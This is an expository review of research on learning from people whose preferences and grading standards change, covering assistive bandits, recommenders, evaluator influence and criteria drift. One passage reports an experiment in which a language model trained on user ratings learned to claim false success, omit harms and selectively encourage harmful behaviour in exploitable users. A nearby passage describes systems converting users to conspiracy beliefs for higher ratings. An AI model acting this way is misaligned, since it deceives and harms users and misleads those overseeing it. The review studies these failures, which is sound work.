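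A later method needs no such hints. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, group neighbouring trajectories into bundles and treat each bundle as the product of a single policy. A larger bundle contains more data but mixes older behaviour with newer. The method works if the learner changes slowly and the observer knows the learning rate. The Hopper contractor who rereads her instructions after 300 comparisons changes her judgement all at once, and any bundle that included comparisons from before and after that moment would mix two incompatible ways of judging.

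In the robot experiments, both Jacq and colleagues and Ramponi and colleagues used only data from the tenth round of training or later. Ramponi and colleagues explain that the first steps were too noisy. These results therefore provide little evidence about complete beginners, whose mistakes are likely to be the largest.

### What exploration reveals

It is easier to tell which of two options someone prefers than by how much. Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, asked whether an observer could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) answers this question for the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown. The observer sees which option the person picks each time but not the payoff.

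Someone who has just moved to a new town might alternate between two cafés. She will quickly drop one if it is much worse, but she will need many visits to tell them apart if they are nearly as good. An observer can therefore infer how much worse the café is from how long she takes to give up on it. If she had already known the cafés, she would have gone straight to the better one, and the observer would have learned only that she preferred it.

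The calculation is simple if she follows an algorithm called successive elimination. She tries the remaining options in turn and keeps a margin of error around each one's average payoff. In the standard version, the margin after n tries of each option is

margin = √(2 × ln(total rounds) / n)

The learner drops an option when its average payoff falls more than two margins below the highest average. The true gap is then probably close to two margins, and the observer can calculate the margin by counting her tries. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and she has 10,000 rounds in total. The estimated gap is 0.61 if she drops the worse option after 200 tries and 0.30 if she drops it after 800.

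Guo and colleagues show that the accuracy of such estimates depends on how much the person explores. For two options, the error is roughly proportional to

√(gap / regret)

Regret is the reward she lost by not choosing the better option from the start. It equals the gap multiplied by the number of times she chose the worse option. To halve the observer's error, she must choose the worse option about four times as often. The researchers prove that no estimation method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, and that their own methods come close to the limit for two common families of algorithm. In simulations with payoffs of 1 and ½, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to regret.

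In practice, the observer has to know a lot about how the person explores. Suppose she picks at random for a fixed number of rounds and then settles on whichever option did best. She does well in the long run, but she would explore for just as long whether the gap between the options was large or small, so the observer can't infer its size from her choices. Even if she does respond to the gap, counting how often she chose each option isn't enough, because the relation between counts and gaps depends on how she explores. If the observer knows the type of algorithm she uses but not the exact width of her margins, it can recover only relative gaps, for example that one option is twice as far behind the best as another.

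Guo and colleagues' method is well suited to automated experiments, where the observer may have the demonstrator's code. They tested it on a simulated search for the charging protocol that gives the longest battery life, and recovered estimates for the protocols that the search had rejected. An observer doesn't have such code for a person, and the researchers note that people are known to add randomness to their choices, which their methods don't yet handle.

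### The best action and the full reward

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee with weaker assumptions about how the person learns. One of their examples is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which ones they like. They study two models of the learner.

A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. A Boltzmann learner chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values over time.

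Finding the best action of a no-regret learner is easy, because the observer can simply guess that it is whatever she did last. In every round after the first, the observer's loss equals the learner's loss in the round before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the opening guess costs at most 1, so

observer's total loss ≤ 1 + f(T)

If the learner's regret over T choices is at most √T, the observer loses at most 101 points over 10,000 choices, or about 1% of the largest possible loss. When the learner acts in several different situations, the observer copies her last action in each and can lose a point on the first guess in each. This method needs no model of how she learns, but it works only because she chooses well overall.

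Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can recover the full reward function of every no-regret learner. For example, a diner who orders the soup on every visit might like all the dishes equally, or she might love the soup and dislike everything else. She has no regret in either case, because no other dish would have been better. With two dishes, her rewards could be (½, ½) or (1, 0), and any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Watching her order more soup doesn't reveal which rewards are hers, so the observer's total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of meals.

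This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because their learners follow a known rule that forces them to try every option. The diner may have been lucky with her first order, and a no-regret guarantee doesn't require her to try anything else.

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never settles completely. She goes on choosing worse options some of the time, at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. The observer can therefore count how often she chooses each option and run the Boltzmann rule backwards:

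estimated reward of option a = (1/β) × ln(share of choices that went to a) + a constant

If she chose three dishes 60, 30 and 10 times and β is 1, the first dish scores 0.69 above the second, and the second scores 1.10 above the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this the averaging strategy. They prove that, with high probability, the error after t choices is at most

(1/κ) × (sampling error + the learner's average error so far)

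The observer's sampling error comes from having seen only t choices, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The learner's average error also shrinks as she learns. If it shrinks at the same rate, the observer's total error over T choices grows only about as fast as √T. This bound applies once the learner has tried every option at least once.

The averaging strategy pools all of a person's choices and fits one fixed reward function, as if she were not learning. Her early mistakes matter less over time because she keeps choosing after she has learned, so they make up a shrinking share of the record. If each worker instead leaves soon after learning the task, the average error never shrinks and the guarantee does not help.

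The other weak point is κ, the smallest share of choices that any option receives, or would receive from someone who knew the true rewards. An option that someone picks 1% of the time makes the bound 100 times looser. As people choose more reliably, their choices provide less information about the options they reject. With a β of 5 and two options whose rewards differ by 1, for example, a fully trained person would choose the worse one only 0.7% of the time.

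Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better method exists for predicting how a fully informed Boltzmann chooser would behave. Its total error would grow at most in proportion to β√(nT) for n options, without the penalty for rarely chosen ones. They make a similar conjecture for people who act in many different situations. They prove neither conjecture, but they show that the first, if true, would also guarantee finding the best action.

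A reward model has to learn the full reward, not only which action is best. RLHF needs scores for answers that are far from the best, since a system writes those early in training, and the gap between two scores determines how strongly training favours one answer over the other. Suppose an annotator reliably picks the best of four answers to a medical question. Her choice isn't enough to tell whether the runner-up was slightly less clear or would have harmed the patient. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a related point about using a reward in a new environment. If the best action is unavailable there, the system has to choose among options that the observer may know nothing about.

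### From actions to ratings

All the learners in these experiments were simulated, and the proofs apply to learners who meet the stated assumptions. Researchers used simulated learners because they can't check whether an observer has inferred the right reward without knowing that reward, and nobody has direct access to what a person really wants. Giles and Chan acknowledge that their model may not be a good description of how people learn. The results show that learning can make behaviour more informative and that ignoring it can lead to worse inferences, but how often either happens with real people is unknown.

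The papers also mostly study people's actions, such as moving around a grid or choosing an option. Giles and Chan count labellers among their examples of learners but didn't simulate any. In some ways ratings are easier to learn from than actions. The diner who always orders soup never reveals what she thinks of the other dishes, but a developer can show an annotator any two answers and ask which is better. The annotator loses nothing by exploring, and the developer can ask about bad answers as often as needed. The developer would learn more about the runner-up from four rankings of the four medical answers than from any number of first choices.

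But the observer in the vending machine example could interpret the switch from A to B only because it had seen the apple come out in between. An annotator typically gets no payoff after a comparison. Her judgement may instead change because of a correction from a reviewer, an answer in the team's chat room or a second look at the instructions. Preference datasets usually don't record these events, so a developer who notices that her labels have changed can't tell what she was reacting to. If the log showed that the Hopper contractor had reopened the instructions just before her 301st comparison, the developer would have a good reason to treat the first 300 differently.

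## Assisting a person whose learning the system affects

People learn what they like from experience, and a household robot or recommender system controls part of what they experience. If the system misinterprets someone's early choices, it may keep them from ever having the experience that would have changed their mind.

### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a simple version of this problem. A person faces a multi-armed bandit, and a robot carries out her choices for her. One of their examples is a robot that helps someone organise a desk while she is still finding out which arrangement suits her. Each round has three steps:

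1. The person requests an option, based on what the robot has tried so far and what each try paid.
2. The robot sees her request and tries either that option or a different one. It has a record of her past requests and its own past choices, but it never sees a payoff.
3. The person sees which option the robot tried and how much it paid.

The robot aims to get the person the highest total payoff. It has to infer the payoffs from her requests, which depend on what it has let her try.

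This is easy if she already knows what she wants. Suppose she requests the best option more often than any other, and her mistakes are random and equally likely in every round. The robot can simply pick whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds they play:

expected regret ≤ the sum over worse options of gap / (√f_best − √f_worse)²

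The gap is the difference between the two options' average rewards, and each f is the share of her requests that go to that option. For a gap of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 if she requests the better option 90% of the time, and 9.9 if she requests it 60% of the time. By contrast, when someone has to learn an ordinary bandit from its rewards, their regret in general keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even with the best strategies.

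### How an assistant can lock in a mistake

The same robot can fail badly when the person it assists is still learning. Chan and colleagues pair it with a greedy learner, who always requests the option that has looked best so far, and give her one option of known value and one of unknown value.

Suppose the robot fetches her lunch. Her usual sandwich is always worth 0.6 to her. A new curry is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the others, so it averages 0.8, but she doesn't know that. She is curious and asks for the curry first, and that day it is worth 0.

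| Day | Her request | Requests so far | Robot fetches | Payoff | Her average for curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curry | Curry 1, sandwich 0 | Curry | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sandwich | Curry 1, sandwich 1 | Sandwich | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Sandwich | Curry 1, sandwich 2 | Sandwich | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot settles the tie on day 2 by following her latest request. After that nothing changes, because her opinion of the curry can't improve unless she eats it again, and she won't ask for it while her opinion is so low. She permanently loses an average of 0.2 a day. Serving curry on day 2 instead wouldn't help, because even a good one would raise her average only to 0.5, still below the sandwich. The first curry is bad one time in five, so she has at least a 20% chance of ending up like this.

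A strictly greedy learner would have got stuck even without the robot, but the robot can also keep someone stuck who would otherwise have kept learning. Suppose that on day 10 she asks for the curry again, just to check. Without the robot, she would have eaten it and learned something. But the robot has now counted eight requests for sandwiches and two for curry, so it brings her a sandwich, which would be the right response if her request were a slip. A robot built for people who make random mistakes filters out the experiments a learner would use to correct her beliefs.

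One remedy is for the robot to experiment on her behalf. It could bring the curry on days 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, regardless of what she asks for. Over 10,000 days, she would get 99 forced curries, about 1% of her lunches. Her average for the curry approaches 0.8, and she starts to ask for it, eventually more often than anything else. Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind, covering every option, brings the average loss per round down to zero, as long as the learner requests the option with the best average to date more often than any other. The proof also assumes that she keeps making requests in the same way after the robot has ignored some of them, which a real person might not do.

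### Five ways of learning

Chan and colleagues then ran simulations with four options over 50 rounds. Each option paid either 1 or 0, with an unknown probability. The simulated people used five learning strategies:

- An ε-greedy learner requests the option with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.
- A win-stay, lose-shift learner sticks with the last option if it paid and switches at random if it didn't.
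- Thompson sampling requests each option as often as it is likely to be the best, given the payoffs so far.
- The upper credible limit (UCL) strategy favours options that might still turn out well, with some random noise. Researchers use it to model how people behave in bandit problems.
- The Gittins index is the best possible strategy for a closely related problem, in which the rounds never end and later payoffs count for less.

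In the first test, which involved no assistance, an observer saw five choices and estimated how often each option paid. The researchers scored the estimate by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true values. An observer who ignored the choices would score 0. In the second test, they trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner and measured how much it changed the learner's total payoff. They ran both tests with the right model of the learner and with a wrong one, in which the person knew the payoffs and only made random slips.

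| Person's strategy | Inference, right model | Inference, wrong model | Change in payoff, right model | Change in payoff, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For three of the five strategies, an observer who ignored learning had a worse estimate than one who made no inference. Assistance based on the wrong model was also worse than no assistance, except when the learner used UCL. Chan and colleagues don't explain this exception. Much of a UCL learner's error may be random noise, which a robot designed to expect random mistakes can filter out.

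With the right model, the robot helped everyone except the Gittins learner, who had little room for improvement and did slightly worse with its help. Chan and colleagues attributed this loss to imperfect training, since the robot could have matched her result by doing whatever she asked.

The simulations also included robots paired with kinds of learner they weren't trained on. A robot trained on ε-greedy learners helped all the others except the Gittins learner, but ε-greedy learners gained only from a robot trained on them. A robot trained on Gittins learners lowered every learner's payoff except the UCL learner's. Knowing that someone is learning is therefore often not enough to help them, and the simulations can't show which of these learners, if any, real people resemble.

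An AI system may not help a person much even if it models her correctly. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a robot an accurate model of a simulated person who was too cautious. When the risky option was better, the robot raised her average return only from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, while an unbiased chooser averaged 100.4. When the safe option was better, she did slightly better without the robot.

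### Why a poor strategy can be easy to assist

Win-stay, lose-shift gained the most from assistance, although it is a poor strategy for a person acting alone. If one option succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 50%, a person who follows it keeps choosing the worse option in one round out of six, because she abandons the better one after every failure.

But her requests reveal every result, because she asks for the same option again if it has just given a reward and for another if it hasn't. The robot can record all the results and follow the best known strategy instead of doing what she asks. In the simulations, her regret with assistance was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of an unassisted Gittins learner. An ε-greedy learner's requests are less informative, since she may ask for a well-tried option again whether or not it has just given a reward.

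Chan and colleagues show that this holds more generally. Across the strategies they tested, the more information a learner's first five requests carried about the best option, the lower her regret was with assistance (correlation −0.82). They also prove that, with four options, a robot that picks a wrong one no more than 5% of the time must have received at least 0.9 bits of information about the best option from her requests, out of the two bits needed to identify it.

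Win-stay, lose-shift has an advantage partly because the robot can intercept a request before it takes effect. In another version of the problem, the robot moves first in each round and either picks an option or lets the person pick. It sees her choice only when it lets her pick, and that choice takes effect, so she loses out with each needless switch.

In this version, the trained robots followed a pattern that Chan and colleagues call explore, observe, exploit. The robot first tried all the options about equally, which gave the person a fair idea of each. It then let her choose for a while, and in the remaining rounds it chose the option she seemed to prefer. A robot trained for someone who already knew the payoffs skipped the exploring. A developer could do something similar by showing new evaluators a wide range of outputs before relying on their judgements, but this would help only if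 the evaluators could find out which outputs were good.

### Recommendations to a user who is still learning

A recommender system usually can't override its users, but it chooses what to offer them. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) model a system that offers a user two items in each round. She picks the one she expects to like more, finds out how much she likes it and updates her expectations. The system sees only which item she picked. These data have the same form as the preference comparisons in RLHF, though here the user also experiences the item she chose.

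Her tastes are fixed, but she has to discover them, and she can judge an item well only if she has tried similar ones. In simplified form, the model assumes that

error in her estimate of an item ≤ c × t^γ × unfamiliarity of the item

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and c and γ describe how well she learns. If items fall into unrelated types, a type's unfamiliarity is one divided by the square root of the number of items of that type she has tried.

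Suppose she has watched 99 thrillers and one documentary. Her unfamiliarity is 0.10 for thrillers and 1.00 for documentaries, so her choice between a thriller and a documentary is weak evidence of which she would enjoy more. If she had watched 50 of each, her unfamiliarity would be 0.14 for both. This more varied exposure would make her slightly worse at judging thrillers but about seven times better at judging documentaries, and her later choices between them would be much better evidence of her tastes.

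Without variety in its recommendations, the system can reinforce its own initial bias. If it slightly favours thrillers at first, it gives her more practice with them. She may then turn down a documentary she would have loved, because she underestimates it. She therefore learns nothing about documentaries and turns down the next one too, and the system counts each refusal as more evidence that she dislikes them. Yao and colleagues point out that this is worse than random noise, because the errors depend on past recommendations and accumulate.

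Their own method tracks the range of tastes her choices could reflect. It offers her pairs of items that would split this range, then discards the part her choice rules out. The difficulty is deciding when her choices are reliable enough to justify discarding part of the range. The method doesn't need to know how she learns, and it allows her to be adventurous, cautious or inconsistent with unfamiliar items.

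Yao and colleagues prove that the system's regret over T rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(½ + γ), where γ is higher for users who learn more slowly. For a user who learns about as efficiently as standard statistical methods, γ is close to 0, and 100 times as many rounds multiply the limit on regret by about 10. With a γ of 0.25, the limit is multiplied by about 32. As γ approaches 0.5, the multiplier approaches 100, which would mean that the system never improves, so the system can learn only if the user does. In simulations, almost all existing methods for learning from pairwise choices failed with a user who was still learning.

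### Teaching people to control a robot

Chan and colleagues had to assume a learning strategy. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead estimate from data how people learn. They describe a person by her internal model, such as her idea of how a robot arm moves, and train a neural network to predict how each new observation changes that model.

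Nobody can record an internal model directly, so the researchers recorded people practising with an unfamiliar robot and assumed that people act almost optimally given what they currently believe. They used the network to search for the course of learning that would make the recorded actions most likely. When planning its movements, the robot treats the person's internal model as part of the situation, along with the arm's position, so it can choose a movement partly for what the person will learn from it.

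Twelve people provided the data for the network, and ten others took part in the test. They steered a robot arm to four targets on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The researchers altered the software to create two unfamiliar robots, each drifting in a different direction. Each participant used one robot that only followed their commands and one that blended their commands with movements meant to teach them about the drift. The order and pairing varied between participants. Each person made three attempts of about a minute with each robot.

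The teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift, which made it easier to notice. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with this robot than with the other (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). It is less clear that teaching made them improve faster, because the change in the gap between the two robots from the first half of the session to the second was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). The robot was still blending in its own movements during these measurements, so the study doesn't show how well people would have steered afterwards without help.

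Participants reported neither better performance (p = 0.689) nor a better understanding of the robot (p = 0.299) with teaching than without. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for participants to feel a difference, and with ten people the study could easily have missed one. Still, asking evaluators may not be a reliable way to learn whether a system has changed how they judge.

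In other experiments, the robot changed the goals of simulated people. One simulated person wanted to put an object in a tray that was already too full, and the robot's sensors had detected an emptier one. The researchers had told the robot only to get the task done with little intervention, not to change her goal. It pushed hard towards the emptier tray early on because she needed less correction once she had adopted the new goal.

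The robot's planning was helpful because the researchers had assumed the robot knew which tray was right. The same planning would work just as well for a robot with the wrong goal. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a bias their method doesn't represent, such as short-sightedness, the network will misidentify it, and the robot may influence people in unintended ways.

### When influencing the evaluator pays

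The best guarantees for assistants exclude this kind of influence by assumption. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person who always knows her current preference and an assistant that sees only her actions and the resulting rewards. Over enough rounds, their methods achieve at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. Her preferences may change from round to round, but the interaction cannot affect how they change.

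If an adversary could choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, no method would work. In one example with three possible preferences and two signals, the adversary can ensure that the assistant matches the preference at most half the time on average, although some fixed code would have matched it at least two thirds of the time. A learner isn't an adversary, so it may still be possible to assist her, but the 63% guarantee doesn't cover someone whose preferences depend on what the assistant does.

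Carroll and colleagues model how a system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. They define influence as any departure from how her evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, the first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points but converts Bob, so each later one gains it 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a person who can change permanently from one state to another. If the second state allows higher average ratings in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

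Shorter planning rules out influence that takes many steps and can make slow influence not worthwhile, but it doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses people's trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, though one that looks further ahead may not.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to exploit the people rating them. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Companies have good reason to use such ratings because they are free, but the ratings contributed to the sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

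In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the model badly for admitting it, so the model learned to claim success. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Only the smoking case involves changing the evaluator, and Williams and colleagues describe that set-up as unrealistic.

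In simulated therapy sessions, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving normally with everyone else. Mixing safety data into the training did little to prevent this, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter the training conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the researchers built the weaknesses into their simulated users, the experiments show how training on exploitable feedback can affect a model, but not how common such feedback is.

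There is less evidence from real users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that people and language models can entrench each other's false beliefs if models learn from people who trust them too much. Conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, became less conceptually diverse around the release of new model versions. This partly fits the hypothesis, but a loss of diversity doesn't show that people and models came to share false beliefs.

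### Which of a person's judgements should count

A developer might try to remove the incentive by choosing more carefully which evaluations the system has to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice and find a serious weakness in each.

| Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
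| Their evaluation at the end | Earlier objections carry no weight |
| Their evaluation at the start | The system may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| Evaluations they would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping their judgement improve further |
| Their evaluation at each moment, with any influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only their immediate evaluation | Some influence pays at once, and the system can't plan |
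| One evaluation chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every evaluation they could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

A learning evaluator's final judgement is attractive to use because it is usually better informed than her earlier ones. The developer would want the Hopper contractor's verdict after she reread the instructions. But she discovered her mistake through a source that the robot didn't control. If the system provides the lesson, a rule that counts only the evaluator's final verdict rewards any lesson that leads her to approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF may resemble this rule, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when its flattery, authoritative tone or omissions may already have won them over.

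Counting the judgement at the start has the opposite problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer collects his feedback, the system will keep showing them to him, and will try to convert him back if he loses interest. Collecting new feedback later may not help, because he may only repeat the view that the system has kept in place. This rule also does not reliably prevent the system from influencing people. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, and a system that serves his original ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate.

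The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is acceptable only if every evaluation the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on. This allows beneficial influence, such as teaching, as long as the person would approve of it both before and after. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction, because the unconverted Bob objects to being shown any conspiracy theories.

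All these examples are deliberately simple, and each shows that a rule can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's evaluations change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between rules is hard even with perfect knowledge. They add that people help one another acceptably without having settled that choice.

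Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the cautious rule would probably lead to inaction in many real situations, and that a system can't avoid influencing the people who use it. They propose to let it influence people within limits. One limit is on how much conflict the system may create between a person's short-term wants and long-term values. Another is on how much she may regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Bob's case would easily meet the limit on regret, because once converted he is glad of what happened. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation. Protecting Bob would depend on those, so a developer would still need to decide which ways of changing his mind count as manipulation.

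## Experiments on how people's grading standards change

Bob, Diana and most of the other learners described so far are invented or simulated. When real people train or grade AI systems, their feedback changes too, but it is often hard to tell whether their judgment has improved.

### Judging against what came before

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

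The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described on its first two walks. On the third walk every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The trainers rated the first step of that walk very differently:

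| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People used to a bad dog tended to praise the same step that the other two groups tended to punish. Tiredness can't easily explain this difference, though it might be the only reason trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on.

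MacGlashan and colleagues infer that people rate an action by how much it improves on what the learner usually does. They model this with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour. For example, if walking through green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, then the detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that usually walks through green, 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, and −4 for a dog that usually takes the shortest route.

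This explanation correctly predicts the feedback for the bad and good dogs, but not for the alright dog. It predicts that trainers would be neutral toward the alright dog, but they punished it, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the good dog. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of training. Feedback in this experiment clearly depended on the dog's history, but "improvement" only approximately describes what people were rating.

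The result is no evidence that anyone's idea of a good walk had changed. All the trainers had the same instructions, so neither the people who praised the detour nor those who punished it had a better standard. Feedback can change because reference points differ, as they did here, or because someone is correcting a mistake, as the Hopper contractor was. The experiment also compared different people, and the researchers' description of the dog may have affected the feedback as much as the two walks did.

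Pooling these ratings would mix judgements of whether the step was good with judgements of whether it was better than before. The second kind is useful if the training method is designed for it. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour, and used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

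### Harsher verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Reference points may also move over months as people get used to better systems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looks for this effect in 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes studied were on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

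For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, the closest thing in the records to a voter's identity, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote.

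Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model did not change during 2024. This is fairly reassuring for reward models trained on preference comparisons, because stricter standards don't affect a comparison if they apply equally to both answers. Thumbs-up ratings are more of a concern, since an answer that earned approval in 2023 might not have earned it from the same person a year later. The ranking could also be stable but wrong, because Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model by the votes themselves. If voters consistently favoured polish over accuracy, the ranking would be just as steady.

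Arena voters did not become harsher after a round with a strong pair of answers, whereas the dog's trainers did react to what they had just seen. But the trainers were watching one dog, while voters saw a new anonymous pair each time, so voters had less reason to compare rounds.

The votes can't show whether the voters had become better judges. People may have noticed more of the flaws in the same answers, which would be learning, or noticed the same flaws and become less willing to tolerate them. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this with answers whose flaws are known in advance. Their records also contain no text, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the data don't capture. However, the rise persisted, at 1.30 points a month, on easy English prompts with no follow-up questions.

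### Criteria that change during grading

Unlike the dog's trainers, who had a clear goal from the start, people who grade a language model's answers often have to work out their criteria first. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people try to do this while testing EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for a model's outputs and uses a person's grades to decide which checks to keep. All nine had built software on language models for a company or product.

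By default, participants graded GPT-3.5's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants spent up to 40 minutes giving each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and talking through their reasoning.

Participants' criteria changed in two ways, both of which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Sometimes participants saw a new kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it, and sometimes they reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which one or more extracted names weren't proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

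If a tweet contained a hashtag such as "#Nike", the model sometimes listed "Nike" without the symbol, and the instructions didn't make clear whether this was allowed. One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it included without the symbol. A third, who was also rethinking the rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Several participants went back and changed earlier grades that no longer matched what they wanted. If someone had failed ten outputs under the strict rule about proper nouns and then relaxed the rule, leaving those grades unchanged would push the tool towards a strict automatic check. Another participant twice failed an output that they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Their grades looked steady even though their opinion had changed.

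Some of these changes look like improvements. The hashtag rule was ambiguous, and noticing that is progress, even if two people then resolve the ambiguity differently. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is more doubtful, since it moved towards what the model happened to produce. Shankar and colleagues had no independent measure of a correct grade, so they could not have said which new criteria were better. They question whether one true set of grades exists, and compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining their standards as new cases come in.

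They also doubt that more time would have settled participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs. That is plausible for people whose model keeps changing, but 40 minutes is too short to show whether their criteria would settle with a fixed model and task. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which makes sense only if much of the drift happens early.

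### What experts add after seeing the answers

It is easier to judge whether a new criterion is an improvement when the grader has professional standards to draw on. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and people who had used such services. Each participant read a request to a chatbot, such as a question about whether a breakfast cereal was healthy, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers from different language models and could revise their criteria. GPT-4o went through the same two stages.

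The experts put most of their specialist knowledge into their first list of criteria. One dietitian wanted breakfast suggestions with at least 8 grams of protein per serving, while a lay user wrote "high fiber foods" and GPT-4o generated "potential cereal substitutions". After seeing the answers, the experts mainly added criteria about layout, tone and whatever was missing. Experts and lay users rarely changed their initial criteria, unlike the EvalGen participants who reinterpreted theirs. The dietitians' years of practice in giving this kind of advice may have made their first criteria more stable.

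Szymanski and colleagues ask whether the additions were real drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. One nutrition expert noticed that an answer left out allergens and added a criterion for them. This is probably an improvement, since allergens matter whichever answers she saw. But some lay users and GPT-4o added a criterion about staying hydrated after an answer mentioned it. Without that answer, the users might never have thought of hydration or noticed that it was missing.

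The study couldn't show whether graders were discovering something about the task or adapting to the answers they had seen, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request. A better test would give each group of graders different answers. Graders would probably be discovering something about the task if the groups' final criteria converged, and adapting if each group's criteria followed the answers it saw.

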